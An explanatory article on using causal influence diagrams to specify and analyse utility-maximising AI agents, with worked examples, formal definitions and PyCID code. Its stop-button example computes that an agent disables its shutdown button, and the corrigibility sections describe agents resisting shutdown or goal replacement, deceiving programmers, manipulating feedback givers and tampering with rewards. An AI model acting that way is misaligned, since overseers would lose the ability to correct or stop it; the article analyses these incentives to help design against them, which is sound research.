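# Specifying utility-maximising AI agents with influence diagrams and causal counterfactuals

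## What an influence diagram is and why one would specify an AI agent with it

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision. Its nodes represent the choice, the uncertain facts around it and whatever the decision-maker cares about. Its arrows show which of these affect which others, and what the decision-maker will know when choosing. Decision analysts invented the notation in the 1970s to help people think through hard choices. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have applied it to artificial agents that choose their actions to maximise a numerical score. Some use the diagrams to work out what such an agent will have reason to do, and others use them to specify exactly which agent to build.

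### One decision, drawn

The agent in these diagrams is a utility maximiser, which means it takes the option with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that option.

Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, gives the example of someone choosing a holiday activity. Her favourite activity in good weather would be a poor choice in bad weather. She must pay a deposit before she knows the weather, but she can check a long-range forecast first. The activity is a decision node, a variable the decision-maker sets, and is usually drawn as a square. The weather and the forecast are chance nodes, drawn as ovals or circles. Her satisfaction is a utility node, which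 most AI papers draw as a diamond.

An arrow into a chance node or a utility node represents influence. The weather influences the forecast, and the weather and the activity together determine her satisfaction. An arrow into a decision node represents information, so the arrow from forecast to activity means that she sees the forecast before she chooses. The forecast does not dictate her choice, and Shachter warns against reading the diagram as a flow chart. Missing arrows matter as much. There is no arrow from activity to weather because her choice does not affect the weather, and none from weather to activity because she cannot see the weather before she chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

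An example with invented numbers shows what the information arrow does. Suppose good and bad weather are equally likely, the beach has a utility of 10 in good weather and 0 in bad, and the museum has a utility of 6 in either. Without a forecast, the beach has an expected utility of 5, so she should choose the museum. If she sees a forecast that is right 80% of the time, the beach's expected utility is 8 after a good forecast and 2 after a bad one. Her best rule is then to book the beach if the forecast is good and the museum otherwise, which gives her an expected utility of 7. A rule like this, which gives an action for each possible observation, is called a policy. Removing the arrow from forecast to activity lowers her best expected utility to 6, even though the weather probabilities and her utilities stay the same.

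The diagram stays the same if a machine makes the decision instead of the holidaymaker. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot observe, so it has to rely on the step count from a fitness tracker, much as the holidaymaker relies on the forecast.

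### From decision analysis to AI

Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s. They recall that a single diagram replaced "awkward manipulations of decision trees", which have a branch for every combination of choices and events and so grow very large as variables are added. Their founding paper, *Influence Diagrams*, written by 1981 and reprinted in 2005, recommends the notation because computers can process it and people without technical training can read it. Research on automated reasoning still took a different direction for a while. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives*, attributes this to influence diagrams' lack of the formal groundwork that Bayesian networks had from the start. A Bayesian network is roughly an influence diagram that has only chance nodes and specifies a probability distribution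 for each node given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it.

The early diagrams also had no settled causal meaning. An arrow into a chance node meant that one variable was relevant to the probability of another, which is a weaker claim than causation. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, illustrate the difference with a bet on a fair coin. If an ordinary influence diagram includes only the bet and whether one wins, it needs no arrow between them, because the probability of winning is one half whichever side one bets on. Yet on any given toss, switching the bet would turn a win into a loss. Heckerman and Shachter introduced the term "causal influence diagram" for diagrams that capture this dependence. In such a diagram, once the values of a variable's parents are fixed, no decision can make any further difference to that variable.

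A year later, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter connected their account to the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and an independent random disturbance. In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid combined such functions with decision nodes. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) based their formal work on this model, which they credited to Dawid and renamed the structural causal influence model.

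Influence diagrams were traditionally used to help a person decide well. From 2019, Everitt's group, based mainly at the AI laboratory DeepMind, applied them to machines. The group assumed that a machine trained on some objective already decides well, and asked what it would then do. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew a dozen or so proposals for safe AI in the same notation so that readers could compare their assumptions. Others adopted the notation. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists applications to agents that tamper with their own reward function, to recommendation systems that polarise their users, and to defining honesty and deception in machines. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI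 system to report what it knows.

### Intervening, observing and asking what would have happened

Causal arrows help answer questions about what would happen if someone changed part of a system, which probabilities alone do not settle. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) introduces the idea with a dice game. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at problem-solving in general.) A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers. The diagram has a node for each die and a node for the score, with an arrow from each die to the score. One can read it as instructions for a simulator, a program that picks a random number for each die and then calculates the score. A score of 12 comes up once in 36 games on average.

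Holtman then copies the diagram and changes only the red die, which now has a 6 on every side. He calls the original the factual world and the altered copy the counterfactual world. Scores in the copy run from 7 to 12, and a 12 comes up one time in six. The change is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from whatever usually determines it, while every other part of the model works as before. The usual notation is do(red = 6), but Holtman avoids it because he finds it too restrictive for the worlds he wants to build.

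If a player with two ordinary dice sees the red one land on 6, her chance of scoring 12 is also one in six. The probabilities match because nothing in the diagram causes the red die's number, so seeing a 6 on it gives no information about the green die. But her observation only selects the one in six games where the red die lands on 6 by chance, whereas the altered die lands on 6 in every game.

Observing a variable and setting it also lead to different probabilities when the variable has causes. Someone who sees a score of 12 from two dice can conclude that both showed 6, but writing 12 on the scorecard regardless of the throw reveals nothing about the dice. In Shachter's similar example, a fuel gauge that reads full is good evidence that the tank will last the journey, but pushing the needle to full adds no fuel. An agent choosing actions has to predict the effects of setting a variable.

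Unlike do(red = 6), real actions seldom affect only one variable directly. Heckerman and Shachter imagine making someone wealthy by giving them a large sum and telling them it is stolen. For most people, this would affect happiness directly as well as through wealth, so it would not count as an intervention on wealth alone.

A counterfactual concerns a particular case. Suppose the green die showed 3 and the red die 2, for a score of 5. With the altered red die, the score would have been 9, because the green die would still show 3. Holtman gives the probability that the counterfactual score beats the factual one as 5/6, since it does so unless the red die had already landed on 6. This assumes the same green throw in both worlds. If the green die is thrown afresh in each, the probability drops to 20/27, about 74%, even though the odds within each world are unchanged. A counterfactual therefore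 needs a rule for what stays fixed between the two worlds, as well as the odds within each.

Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, distrusts this extra ingredient. To decide whether to take aspirin for a headache, he argues, one needs only the probability distributions for how long the headache will last with and without it, and then chooses the option with the smaller expected loss. To say how much longer a particular headache would have lasted without the aspirin, one must also assume how the two outcomes are related in the same person on the same day. No data can settle that, since nobody can both take the aspirin and not take it. Two models can therefore make the same predictions for every possible experiment and still imply different answers for the single case. This is a serious objection to counterfactuals presented as findings about patients,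 but it has much less force when an engineer defines the altered world and stipulates what stays the same in it, as Holtman does.

### Theory or specification

The same diagram can be a theory of how people play a game or the specification of the game. Suppose someone plays the dice game, throws two 1s, and records a score of 12. This refutes the diagram if the diagram is a theory, but if it is the specification, the player made a mistake and the diagram doesn't need to change.

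In much of the DeepMind work, a diagram is a theory about a system. A diagram of a trained recommendation system, for example, is a claim about what the system optimises and can affect, and the claim may be false. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's utility is "a kind of fiction". After training, many systems run with frozen parameters and receive no reward. Such a system still acts as if it were pursuing the reward it had in training, and these researchers judge the diagram by whether treating the system as a reward-maximiser predicts its behaviour well.

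Holtman uses diagrams to specify what the agent's computing core must output for each input, so a core that outputs anything else is faulty. The diagrams leave the environment open, since designers can't specify it. Because the diagrams are specifications, he can also put deliberate falsehoods into them. He has the agent work out its best action in a world that differs from the real one by design, and then carry out that action in the real one. The altered world would be a mistake in a theory, but in a specification it serves as a safety device. A specification can still fail if nobody implements it properly. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which also aims to install incentives in AI agents rather than analyse the ones they have, makes this point about incentives. An incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem has no effect on behaviour, however one describes it.

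Holtman uses diagrams rather than plain English or a page of equations partly because, he argues, English cannot accurately express the self-reference inside a learning machine, which acts in a world, builds a model of that world from its own records, and then plans inside the model. He also wants people who work on policy to be able to follow the argument, though he admits that his notation still has too much mathematics for some of them. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues stress that one diagram shows what the agent controls, what it is trying to achieve, and what it knows when it acts. A sentence such as "the agent does not care about the stop button" leaves all three vague.

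### What designers want from such an agent

Two aims run through this literature. One is corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept shutdown and correction without manipulating the people who give it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask at least four things of a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
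- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents, which must be corrigible too.

The other aim is value learning, which means designing an agent to infer from evidence what people want and to act accordingly. The evidence might be ratings or demonstrations that people supply, or simply what they do. Value learning is meant to help because people are bad at writing down their goals. Holtman expects any goal that humans specify for a very capable system to be somewhat inaccurate, and worries that the system may achieve it perfectly, with very harmful side effects.

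A plain utility maximiser endangers both aims, even without malice or a survival instinct. Suppose an agent maximises some utility function U. If its programmers switch it off, it will usually achieve less U. If they replace U with a better function U*, the future agent will stop working for U, which is a loss as measured by U. So the agent has reason to prevent both, and the easiest way may be to deceive the programmers into believing that it already pursues U*. This is true even if the agent understands that they meant U* all along, because U does not depend on what they meant. Value learning has a similar problem. The agent can influence the people who supply the evidence, and perhaps also the machinery that turns the evidence into a score. If changing the people is easier than pleasing them, the agent can get a higher score by changing them.

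Soares and colleagues argue that making the agent unsure of its goal is not a sufficient remedy. They describe an agent that must maximise people's internal satisfaction but does not yet know what produces it. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. They also object to penalties for deception, which give the agent reason to look for ways to mislead its programmers that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They say a designer whose toaster burns the bread should not add a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

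Researchers want an agent that has no incentive to control its shutdown button, but in 2015 they knew of no utility function that met all their requirements for even a simple button. Causal influence diagrams make this goal precise. An agent has reason to control the button only if its action can affect the button and the button can affect its utility. The diagram shows this as a chain of arrows from the action through the button to the utility, so a designer can look for an arrow to remove.

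## Drawing an agent and computing what it will do

Suppose an agent produces something of value while it runs, and its operators can stop it with a button. Before it starts work, the agent either leaves the button alone, disables it, or prepares for a clean shutdown, for instance by saving its work. The operators press the button with probability 1/2 unless the agent has disabled it, in which case nobody can press it. If the agent keeps running, its output is worth 10 if it left the button alone, and 9 if it disabled the button or prepared for shutdown, because those actions take time. If the operators stop it, the result is worth 4 if it prepared and 0 if it didn't.

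To work out what the agent will do, a modeller chooses the variables, marks which are decisions and which are utilities, and draws the arrows, including those that show what the agent observes. The modeller then specifies the functions and probabilities, and searches for the policy with the highest expected utility.

### From a story to a diagram

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) advise modellers to choose variables that matter as a means of influence or for their own sake, and to be clear how one would measure and set each one. A variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another by definition.

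The stop button example needs only three variables: the action A (leave, disable or prepare), the button B (pressed or not) and the utility U. If disabling always works, "the button is out of order" should not be a fourth variable, because A = disable would rule out one of its values. If disabling sometimes failed, "the button is out of order" should be a separate variable.

The level of detail in a diagram is partly a matter of taste. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues sometimes use one node for the whole state of the environment and sometimes give the reward function its own node. A modeller can often leave out an intermediate variable, but a common cause usually has to stay. In one of their examples, an agent learns from human feedback. People's preferences influence every piece of feedback, so the pieces are correlated, and a diagram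 without a node for the preferences could not account for the correlation.

In the stop-button diagram, A is a square, B a circle and U a diamond. A has an arrow to B because disabling the button prevents a press, and an arrow to U because the action directly affects the value of the output. B also has an arrow to U. No arrow enters A because the agent acts without any information about whether the button will be pressed. Everitt and colleagues' general test for causal arrows is that a chain of arrows should lead from X to Y if and only if changing X from outside could affect Y.

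### The formal model and its solution

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define a causal influence diagram (CID) as a directed acyclic graph with chance, decision and utility nodes. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. Pa(V) stands for the parents of a node V, and the parents of a decision are its observations.

A CID contains no numbers. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) supplies them, and has four parts, ⟨G, E, F, P⟩:

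- G is a CID in which every variable has finitely many possible values. The values of utility nodes are real numbers.
- E contains a background variable E_V for each node V, which stands for influences on V that the diagram leaves out.
- F contains a function f_V for every node except the decisions, so that V = f_V(Pa(V), E_V).
- P gives the probabilities of the background variables, which are independent of one another.

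In the stop button example, E_B records whether someone tries to press the button, which has probability 1/2. The function f_B sets B to "pressed" if someone tries and the agent has not disabled the button. The function f_U assigns the values 10, 9, 4 and 0 as in the story.

The decision has no function until the agent supplies one, called a policy. With a single decision D, a policy π sets D = π(Pa(D), E_D), where E_D lets the agent randomise. Adding π to F turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model, in which every variable has a function and therefore a probability distribution. The policy's expected utility is the mean of the sum of the utility nodes in that model, and an optimal policy maximises this mean.

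Since the agent observes nothing in this example, its policy is just a choice of action:

| Action | Chance of a press | Worth if it runs on | Worth if stopped | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1/2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Disable | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Prepare | 1/2 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |

The agent disables the button, giving up one unit of output to remove an even chance of ending with nothing. Disabling is the best action whenever the chance of a press is above 1/10. If that chance is p, leaving the button alone is worth 10 − 10p, preparing is worth 9 − 5p, and disabling is worth 9. Preparing is never the best action, because disabling gives up the same unit of output and removes the risk entirely.

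Once a policy is in place, an intervention such as do(B = not pressed) replaces f_B with a constant. Its effect can depend on whether the agent knows about it when choosing a policy. Kenton and colleagues call the intervention pre-policy if the agent knows and post-policy if it doesn't. If the operators announce beforehand that nobody will press the button, the agent leaves the button alone and gets 10. If they decide this only after the agent has settled on its policy, the agent still disables the button and gets 9.

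The background variables also determine counterfactuals. Suppose the agent disabled the button and someone then tried to press it. If the agent had prepared instead, E_B would have been the same, so the press would have worked and the result would have been worth 4.

As Everitt and colleagues point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, a CID describes an agent that "knows" the situation it faces, because its designers built it for that situation or trained it there. Errors from limited reasoning hardly show up in such an analysis.

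### Agents that act over time

Most agents act repeatedly. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, standardly models this as a Markov decision process (MDP). At time step t, the environment is in state S_t and the agent takes action A_t. The probability of the next state, T(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t), depends only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a reward R_t in each state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

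A CID of an MDP repeats the same pattern at each time step. The state S_t has arrows to the next state S_{t+1} and the utility node R_t, and an information arrow, usually dotted, to the decision node A_t. A_t also has an arrow to S_{t+1}. Three states and two actions are enough to show the pattern.

Holtman weights the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. An agent that runs forever generally needs a γ below 1, since otherwise its total reward may be infinite. To define the optimal policy, he copies the diagram, turns every decision node into a chance node, and writes the same trial policy above each one. The copy is an ordinary probabilistic model with an expected utility, and the optimal policy is the trial policy that maximises this utility. Holtman also defines an approximately optimal policy, because real agents can seldom compute the exact one.

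In the basic MDP diagram, the agent sees only the current state, which is all it needs because it knows the transition probabilities and the reward function. Now suppose it does not know whether diamonds or rocks earn reward. The modeller adds a chance node Θ_R for the unknown part of the reward function, with an arrow to every reward. A similar node Θ_T, with an arrow to every state after the initial one, can represent what the agent does not know about transitions. The agent cannot observe either node, so neither has an arrow into an action. But the agent can learn about them from the past. For example, if the reward rose after the agent pushed a diamond into the goal area, diamonds probably earn reward. So A_2 needs information arrows from the earlier states, actions and rewards as well as from S_2.

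Many agents also see only part of their surroundings, as a robot does through a camera. In that case, each state S_t has an arrow to an observation node O_t, and the information arrow into A_t comes from O_t instead of S_t. Past observations and rewards also need arrows into A_t, even if the agent knows the transition and reward functions, because they are evidence about the hidden state. The modeller can then treat any unknown parameters as part of the hidden state instead of giving them separate nodes.

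### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, its policy consists of a decision rule for each one. Traditional influence diagrams assume "no forgetting", which means that at each decision the agent remembers everything it knew and did at earlier ones. Limited-memory influence diagrams drop this assumption, so the agent remembers something at a decision only if the diagram has an arrow from it to that decision.

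*Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013) gives the example of a breeder who raises pigs for four months and then sells them. A pig may catch a disease, which lowers its sale price. A vet gives each pig an unreliable test every month, and the result informs the decision whether to pay for treatment. The breeder keeps no records of individual pigs, so each treatment decision has only one information arrow, from that month's test. If he kept records, the later decisions would also have arrows from the earlier tests and treatments.

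Whether to treat a pig now depends partly on what the breeder will do next month, so the usual method works backwards from the last decision. It finds the best rule for that decision, turns the decision into a chance node that follows the rule, and then does the same for the decision before it. Nilsson and Lauritzen call this single policy updating.

Working backwards is guaranteed to find an optimal policy if the diagram is "soluble", which means roughly that the agent can choose its best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines this formally by giving each decision an extra parent that represents its rule. The diagram is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that, for each decision, once the agent's observations and action there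 are known, the rules for earlier decisions give no further information about the utilities that decision can affect. Diagrams without forgetting are always soluble, and so are some with forgetting. The pig breeder's diagram is not soluble, because what a positive test implies in the third month depends on which pigs his earlier rules led him to treat, and he has no record of that.

*Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* (2013) describes a version of single policy updating for diagrams that fail the test. This version starts from any policy, replaces one decision rule at a time with the best alternative given all the others, and stops when no single replacement improves the policy. The resulting policy can be poor. In a game from *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011), players in separate rooms take turns adding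 a ball to an urn or removing one, without seeing the urn or each other's moves. Removing a ball from an empty urn puts two balls in, and adding a ball to an urn with two has no effect. The players win if the urn ends up empty.

Two players have an urn that starts empty. They win if the first adds a ball and the second removes it. Suppose the search starts from the policy "remove, then add", which leaves two balls. Changing only the first move still leaves two, and changing only the second leaves one. No single change helps, so the search stops at a losing policy.

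Mauá and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is NP-complete even for limited-memory diagrams with a very simple, nearly tree-like structure and at most three values per variable, so no known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. Many cases are still manageable. Their algorithm, which discards any partial policy that another one beats, found exact solutions for randomly generated diagrams with up to 150 variables and 10^64 possible policies.

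Current research often uses general-purpose optimisation software to search for the best policy. In *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*, Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) define one variable for each pairing of an action with a set of observations. The variable is 1 if the agent takes that action after those observations and 0 otherwise, and the software looks for the best combination of values. Earlier methods of this type work well for problems that repeat the same structure at every step, but the new one is much faster for diagrams that lack such a pattern and have variables with many possible values. Terho and colleagues also warn about the default methods in two established programs, GeNIe and Hugin. GeNIe's assumes that the agent forgets nothing, and Hugin's may stop at a policy that no single change improves, as in the urn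 game.

For small diagrams, researchers can use PyCID, a free Python library that Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, introduced for causal influence diagrams. The user lists the arrows and names the decisions and utilities, and the library treats every other node as a chance node. The stop-button example takes a few lines:

```python
import pycid

cid = pycid.CID(
    [("A", "B"), ("A", "U"), ("B", "U")],
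    decisions=["A"],
    utilities=["U"],
)
cid.add_cpds(
    A=["leave", "disable", "prepare"],
    B=lambda A: pycid.bernoulli(0 if A == "disable" else 0.5),
    U=lambda A, B: (4 if A == "prepare" else 0) if B == 1
                   else (10 if A == "leave" else 9),
)
solution = cid.solve()
cid.add_cpds(solution["A"])
cid.expected_utility({})
```

The call to `solve` finds the optimal rule, which is to disable the button, and the last line gives its expected utility of 9. Adding `intervention={"A": "prepare"}` to that line gives 6.5. Since version 0.7, argument names in these functions must match the node names exactly, including case, according to the page for the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* package. The library can also find equilibria among several agents and run the graphical incentive tests that researchers apply to a diagram before adding any numbers.

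### Common drawing errors

A missing arrow can reverse the prediction. If the modeller forgets that the agent can disable the button, and so leaves out the arrow from A to B, the model gives a 1/2 chance of a press whatever the agent does. The expected utilities are then 5 for leaving, 4.5 for disabling and 6.5 for preparing. The modeller expects a clean shutdown, but the real agent disables the button. An unnecessary arrow does less harm because, as Everitt and colleagues note in *Reward Tampering Problems*, an arrow allows one variable to depend on another but doesn't require it to.

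The error is harder to spot in a system with several parts. Kenton and colleagues discuss the actor-critic design, in which a critic estimates the reward each action would bring and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. One plausible diagram treats only the critic as an agent, with accurate estimates as its goal. This diagram has no chain of arrows from the critic's decision through the state of the environment to its utility, so it wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the environment. The modeller can fix this by drawing the actor as a second agent, or by drawing the whole system as one agent whose action affects the state and the reward.

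Another common error is to misrepresent what the agent can observe. Suppose the stop-button agent gets a reliable warning whenever someone is about to press the button. Its best policy is to disable the button after a warning and otherwise leave it alone, which has an expected utility of 9.5. A modeller who draws an information arrow for the warning when the agent doesn't receive one will expect the button to survive half the time, but the agent will always disable it. Leaving the arrow out when the agent does receive the warning is more dangerous, because the button will work at every inspection where nobody is about to press it but fail whenever someone needs it.

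Information arrows can also mislead readers if a decision node stands for a whole policy. Kenton and colleagues found an example of this in an earlier diagram of an agent whose actions a human can override. The diagram's arrow from the override to the agent's policy could suggest that the agent sees each override before it acts, although the agent can only adapt its policy to how overrides generally work.

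Modellers also go wrong when they put what the designer wants into the utility node but the agent is rewarded for something else. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives from the implemented reward function, usually a program on a nearby computer. Suppose the designer of the stop-button agent dislikes disabled buttons, so she subtracts 20 for them in her diagram but never adds the penalty to the program. In her diagram, disabling the button is worth −11 and preparing is the best action, at 6.5. The agent still receives 9 for disabling the button, so it disables it. Her diagram should have the observed reward in the utility node and, if she wants to show her own valuation, a separate chance node for it.

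## Reading from the diagram what the agent has reason to know and to control

A correct diagram limits what the agent can have reason to do, even before anyone adds numbers. The chain of arrows through the stop button is one example. The 2021 paper *Agent Incentives* proved theorems about four properties that a variable can have:

- **Value of information:** the agent could get more utility if it observed the variable before deciding.
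- **Response incentive:** under every optimal policy, the decision depends on the variable.
- **Value of control:** the agent could get more utility if it could set the variable itself.
- **Instrumental control incentive:** the agent gains utility through the influence its decision already has on the variable.

Each property has a graphical test that uses only the diagram's arrows and node types. A test is sound if every variable it rules out lacks the property in every SCIM with that diagram. It is complete if every variable it lets through has the property in at least one such SCIM, so no other sound test based on the diagram alone could rule out more. All four tests are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) extends the 2021 paper, which Carey co-wrote, and adds several later results.

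### Which observations are worth having

The value of information of a variable X is the agent's best expected utility with an information arrow from X to the decision, minus its best expected utility without one. In the holiday example, the forecast raises the best expected utility from 6 to 7, so its value is 1. X must not be downstream of the decision, because an agent cannot see the consequences of its choice before it chooses.

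To find out from the arrows whether an observation could be useful, one has to know whether it carries information about the utility that the agent does not already have. The standard tool is d-separation. It considers every path between two variables, including paths that run against the arrows, and checks whether the variables one already knows block it. There are three patterns to look for:

- In a chain, X → Y → Z, knowing Y blocks the path. Once someone knows Y, X reveals nothing more about Z by this route.
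- In a fork, X ← Y → Z, knowing the common cause Y also blocks the path.
- In a collider, X → Y ← Z, the path is blocked from the start, and knowing Y or anything downstream of Y opens it.

Holtman's dice game contains a collider. The player can infer nothing about the red die from the green one until they learn the score. If the score is 9 and the green die shows 4, the red die must show 5.

If the known variables block every path between X and Z, they d-separate X and Z, which are then independent given those variables in every model with that diagram. If any path stays open, X and Z are d-connected and are dependent in at least some of those models.

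An observation W is requisite if it is d-connected to a utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and all the other observations. It is nonrequisite if

W ⊥ U_D | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {W},

where U_D is the set of utility nodes downstream of D and ⊥ stands for d-separation. Nonrequisite observations have no value of information. To test a variable that the agent does not observe, the modeller adds an information arrow from it and applies the same rule.

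The first of the two main examples in *Agent Incentives* is a system that predicts applicants' university grades, which the university uses to decide whom to admit. The system sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. In this invented population, race influences which high school a student attends, the high school influences the quality of the student's education, and education influences the grade. Gender influences none of these. The diagram therefore has a chain

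race → high school → education → grade → accuracy,

an arrow from the predicted grade to accuracy, and information arrows into the predicted grade from high school and gender.

High school is requisite because the path through education and grade to accuracy is open. Gender is nonrequisite because both of its paths to accuracy are blocked. Its only arrow goes to the predicted grade. One path continues from there straight to accuracy, and it is blocked because the prediction is the middle of a chain and is in the known set. The other path turns back through high school, which blocks it.

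Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants come equally from two schools, and that 80% of students from one and 30% from the other get good grades. A system that is given the applicant's school should predict a good grade for the first group and a poor one for the second, and is right 75% of the time. Without that information, it should predict a good grade for everyone, and is right 55% of the time. If a correct prediction has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of information of high school is 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.2.

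The soundness proof shows that an agent can ignore a nonrequisite observation without losing expected utility. The agent can follow any optimal policy but always act as if it had seen one fixed possible value of that observation, because the observation carries no further information about any utility the agent can affect.

Completeness is harder to prove because it requires constructing a model in which the observation is valuable. An open path alone does not guarantee this, since an observation can change the odds of an outcome without changing the best action. If the path has no colliders, the model can be a guessing game in which the agent gets a utility of 1 for matching a coin toss. Seeing the toss raises its expected utility from 1/2 to 1.

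If the path has colliders, the construction works like a simple code. Let S₀ and S₁ be independent fair coin tosses with values 1 and −1. The agent sees S₀ and the product S₀S₁, and must match S₁. The product alone shows only whether the two tosses agree, so S₁ is still equally likely to be 1 or −1. But the agent can recover S₁ by multiplying the product by S₀.

### What the decision responds to

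An agent can respond to variables it never observes. The definition of a response incentive covers these variables by using interventions made after the agent has chosen its policy. A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the decision in some possible situation. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

To test for a response incentive graphically, the modeller first deletes the information arrows from all nonrequisite observations, which gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. X can have a response incentive exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from X to the decision. Soundness follows from the argument about ignoring observations. Some optimal policy uses only the requisite ones, and if X influences none of those, that policy doesn't respond to X. The completeness proof reuses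 the coded guessing game, with an intervention on X that removes the signal the agent needs.

In the grade example, the minimal reduction removes the arrow from gender to the predicted grade but keeps the path from race through high school, so of the two, only race can have a response incentive. Race has no value of information, because the system already observes the high school and race adds no further information about the grade. A predictor can therefore have an incentive to treat applicants differently because of their race even if observing race would not improve its predictions.

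Carey connects this result to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction would have been the same if the applicant's race or other protected attribute had been different. If the attribute has a response incentive, every optimal predictor violates this standard. If it does not, at least one optimal predictor meets it. Without a response incentive, some predictors that take gender as an input could still violate the standard, for example by arbitrarily lowering women's predicted grades, but doing so would not help them meet their objective.

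The university can remove the response incentive on race by withholding the high school from the agent, so that no directed path leads from race to the prediction. With the numbers above, this would reduce accuracy from 75% to 55%. If the university instead replaced the high school with a direct measure of education, race would still influence the prediction through school and education.

The test can find the path of such an influence but cannot determine whether the influence is unfair. Carey discusses the disputed case of admissions at Berkeley, where the university rejected women more often than men, but women had more often applied to departments with low admission rates. One can argue that the university is not being unfair if gender affects admission through the applicant's own choice of department.

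In safety work, a response incentive is often desirable, since an agent that should shut down on command has to respond to the command. But the test doesn't show whether the response is right. In the version of the stop-button example where the agent gets a warning before each press, the warning has a response incentive, and the agent responds by disabling the button.

### What the agent would gain by controlling

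The value of control of X is how much the agent's best expected utility rises when it can choose how X behaves as well as its own policy. If the holidaymaker could set the weather, she would make it good and go to the beach. Her expected utility would rise from 7 to 10, so control of the weather has a value of 3. If she could instead control the forecast, she would make it perfectly accurate. She would then get 10 in good weather and 6 in bad, an average of 8, so control of the forecast has a value of 1.

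X can have value of control exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. The path may pass through the decision, as it does from the forecast through the activity to her satisfaction. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* separates these indirect cases from direct ones. The system that recommends calories would gain directly from controlling how much a person exercises. It would gain from controlling the step count or the tracker's firmware only because that could give it better information.

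*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes value of control as showing what an agent would like to influence if it could. It doesn't show what the agent will try to influence, because the agent may have no means of doing so. The holidaymaker, for example, cannot change the weather, however much she would gain from it. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if it can influence that variable and would gain by doing so.

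Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, written U_{X_d}, where d is some action other than the one the agent actually takes. The calculation has two steps. Holding all background chance fixed, first find the value X would have had if the agent had taken d. Then return to the agent's actual action, force X to have that value, and calculate the utility. This changes the effect of the action on X while leaving its other effects alone. In a decision context pa, meaning a particular set of observed values, X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy,

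E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

In the original stop-button example, the agent disables the button and has an expected utility of 9. Let d be the action of leaving the button alone. Under d, the operators would press the button half the time. Now keep the agent's actual action, with its cost in time, but let the button behave as it would have under d. The agent keeps running half the time, for an output worth 9, and the operators stop it half the time, for an output worth 0. The expected utility is

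E[U_{B_leave}] = 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 0 = 4.5.

Since 4.5 differs from 9, the button has an instrumental control incentive. Half of the agent's expected utility comes from its effect on the button.

Everitt and colleagues also picture the calculation by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy affects its utility. In the stop-button example, changing that copy from "disable" to "leave" lowers the agent's utility by 4.5.

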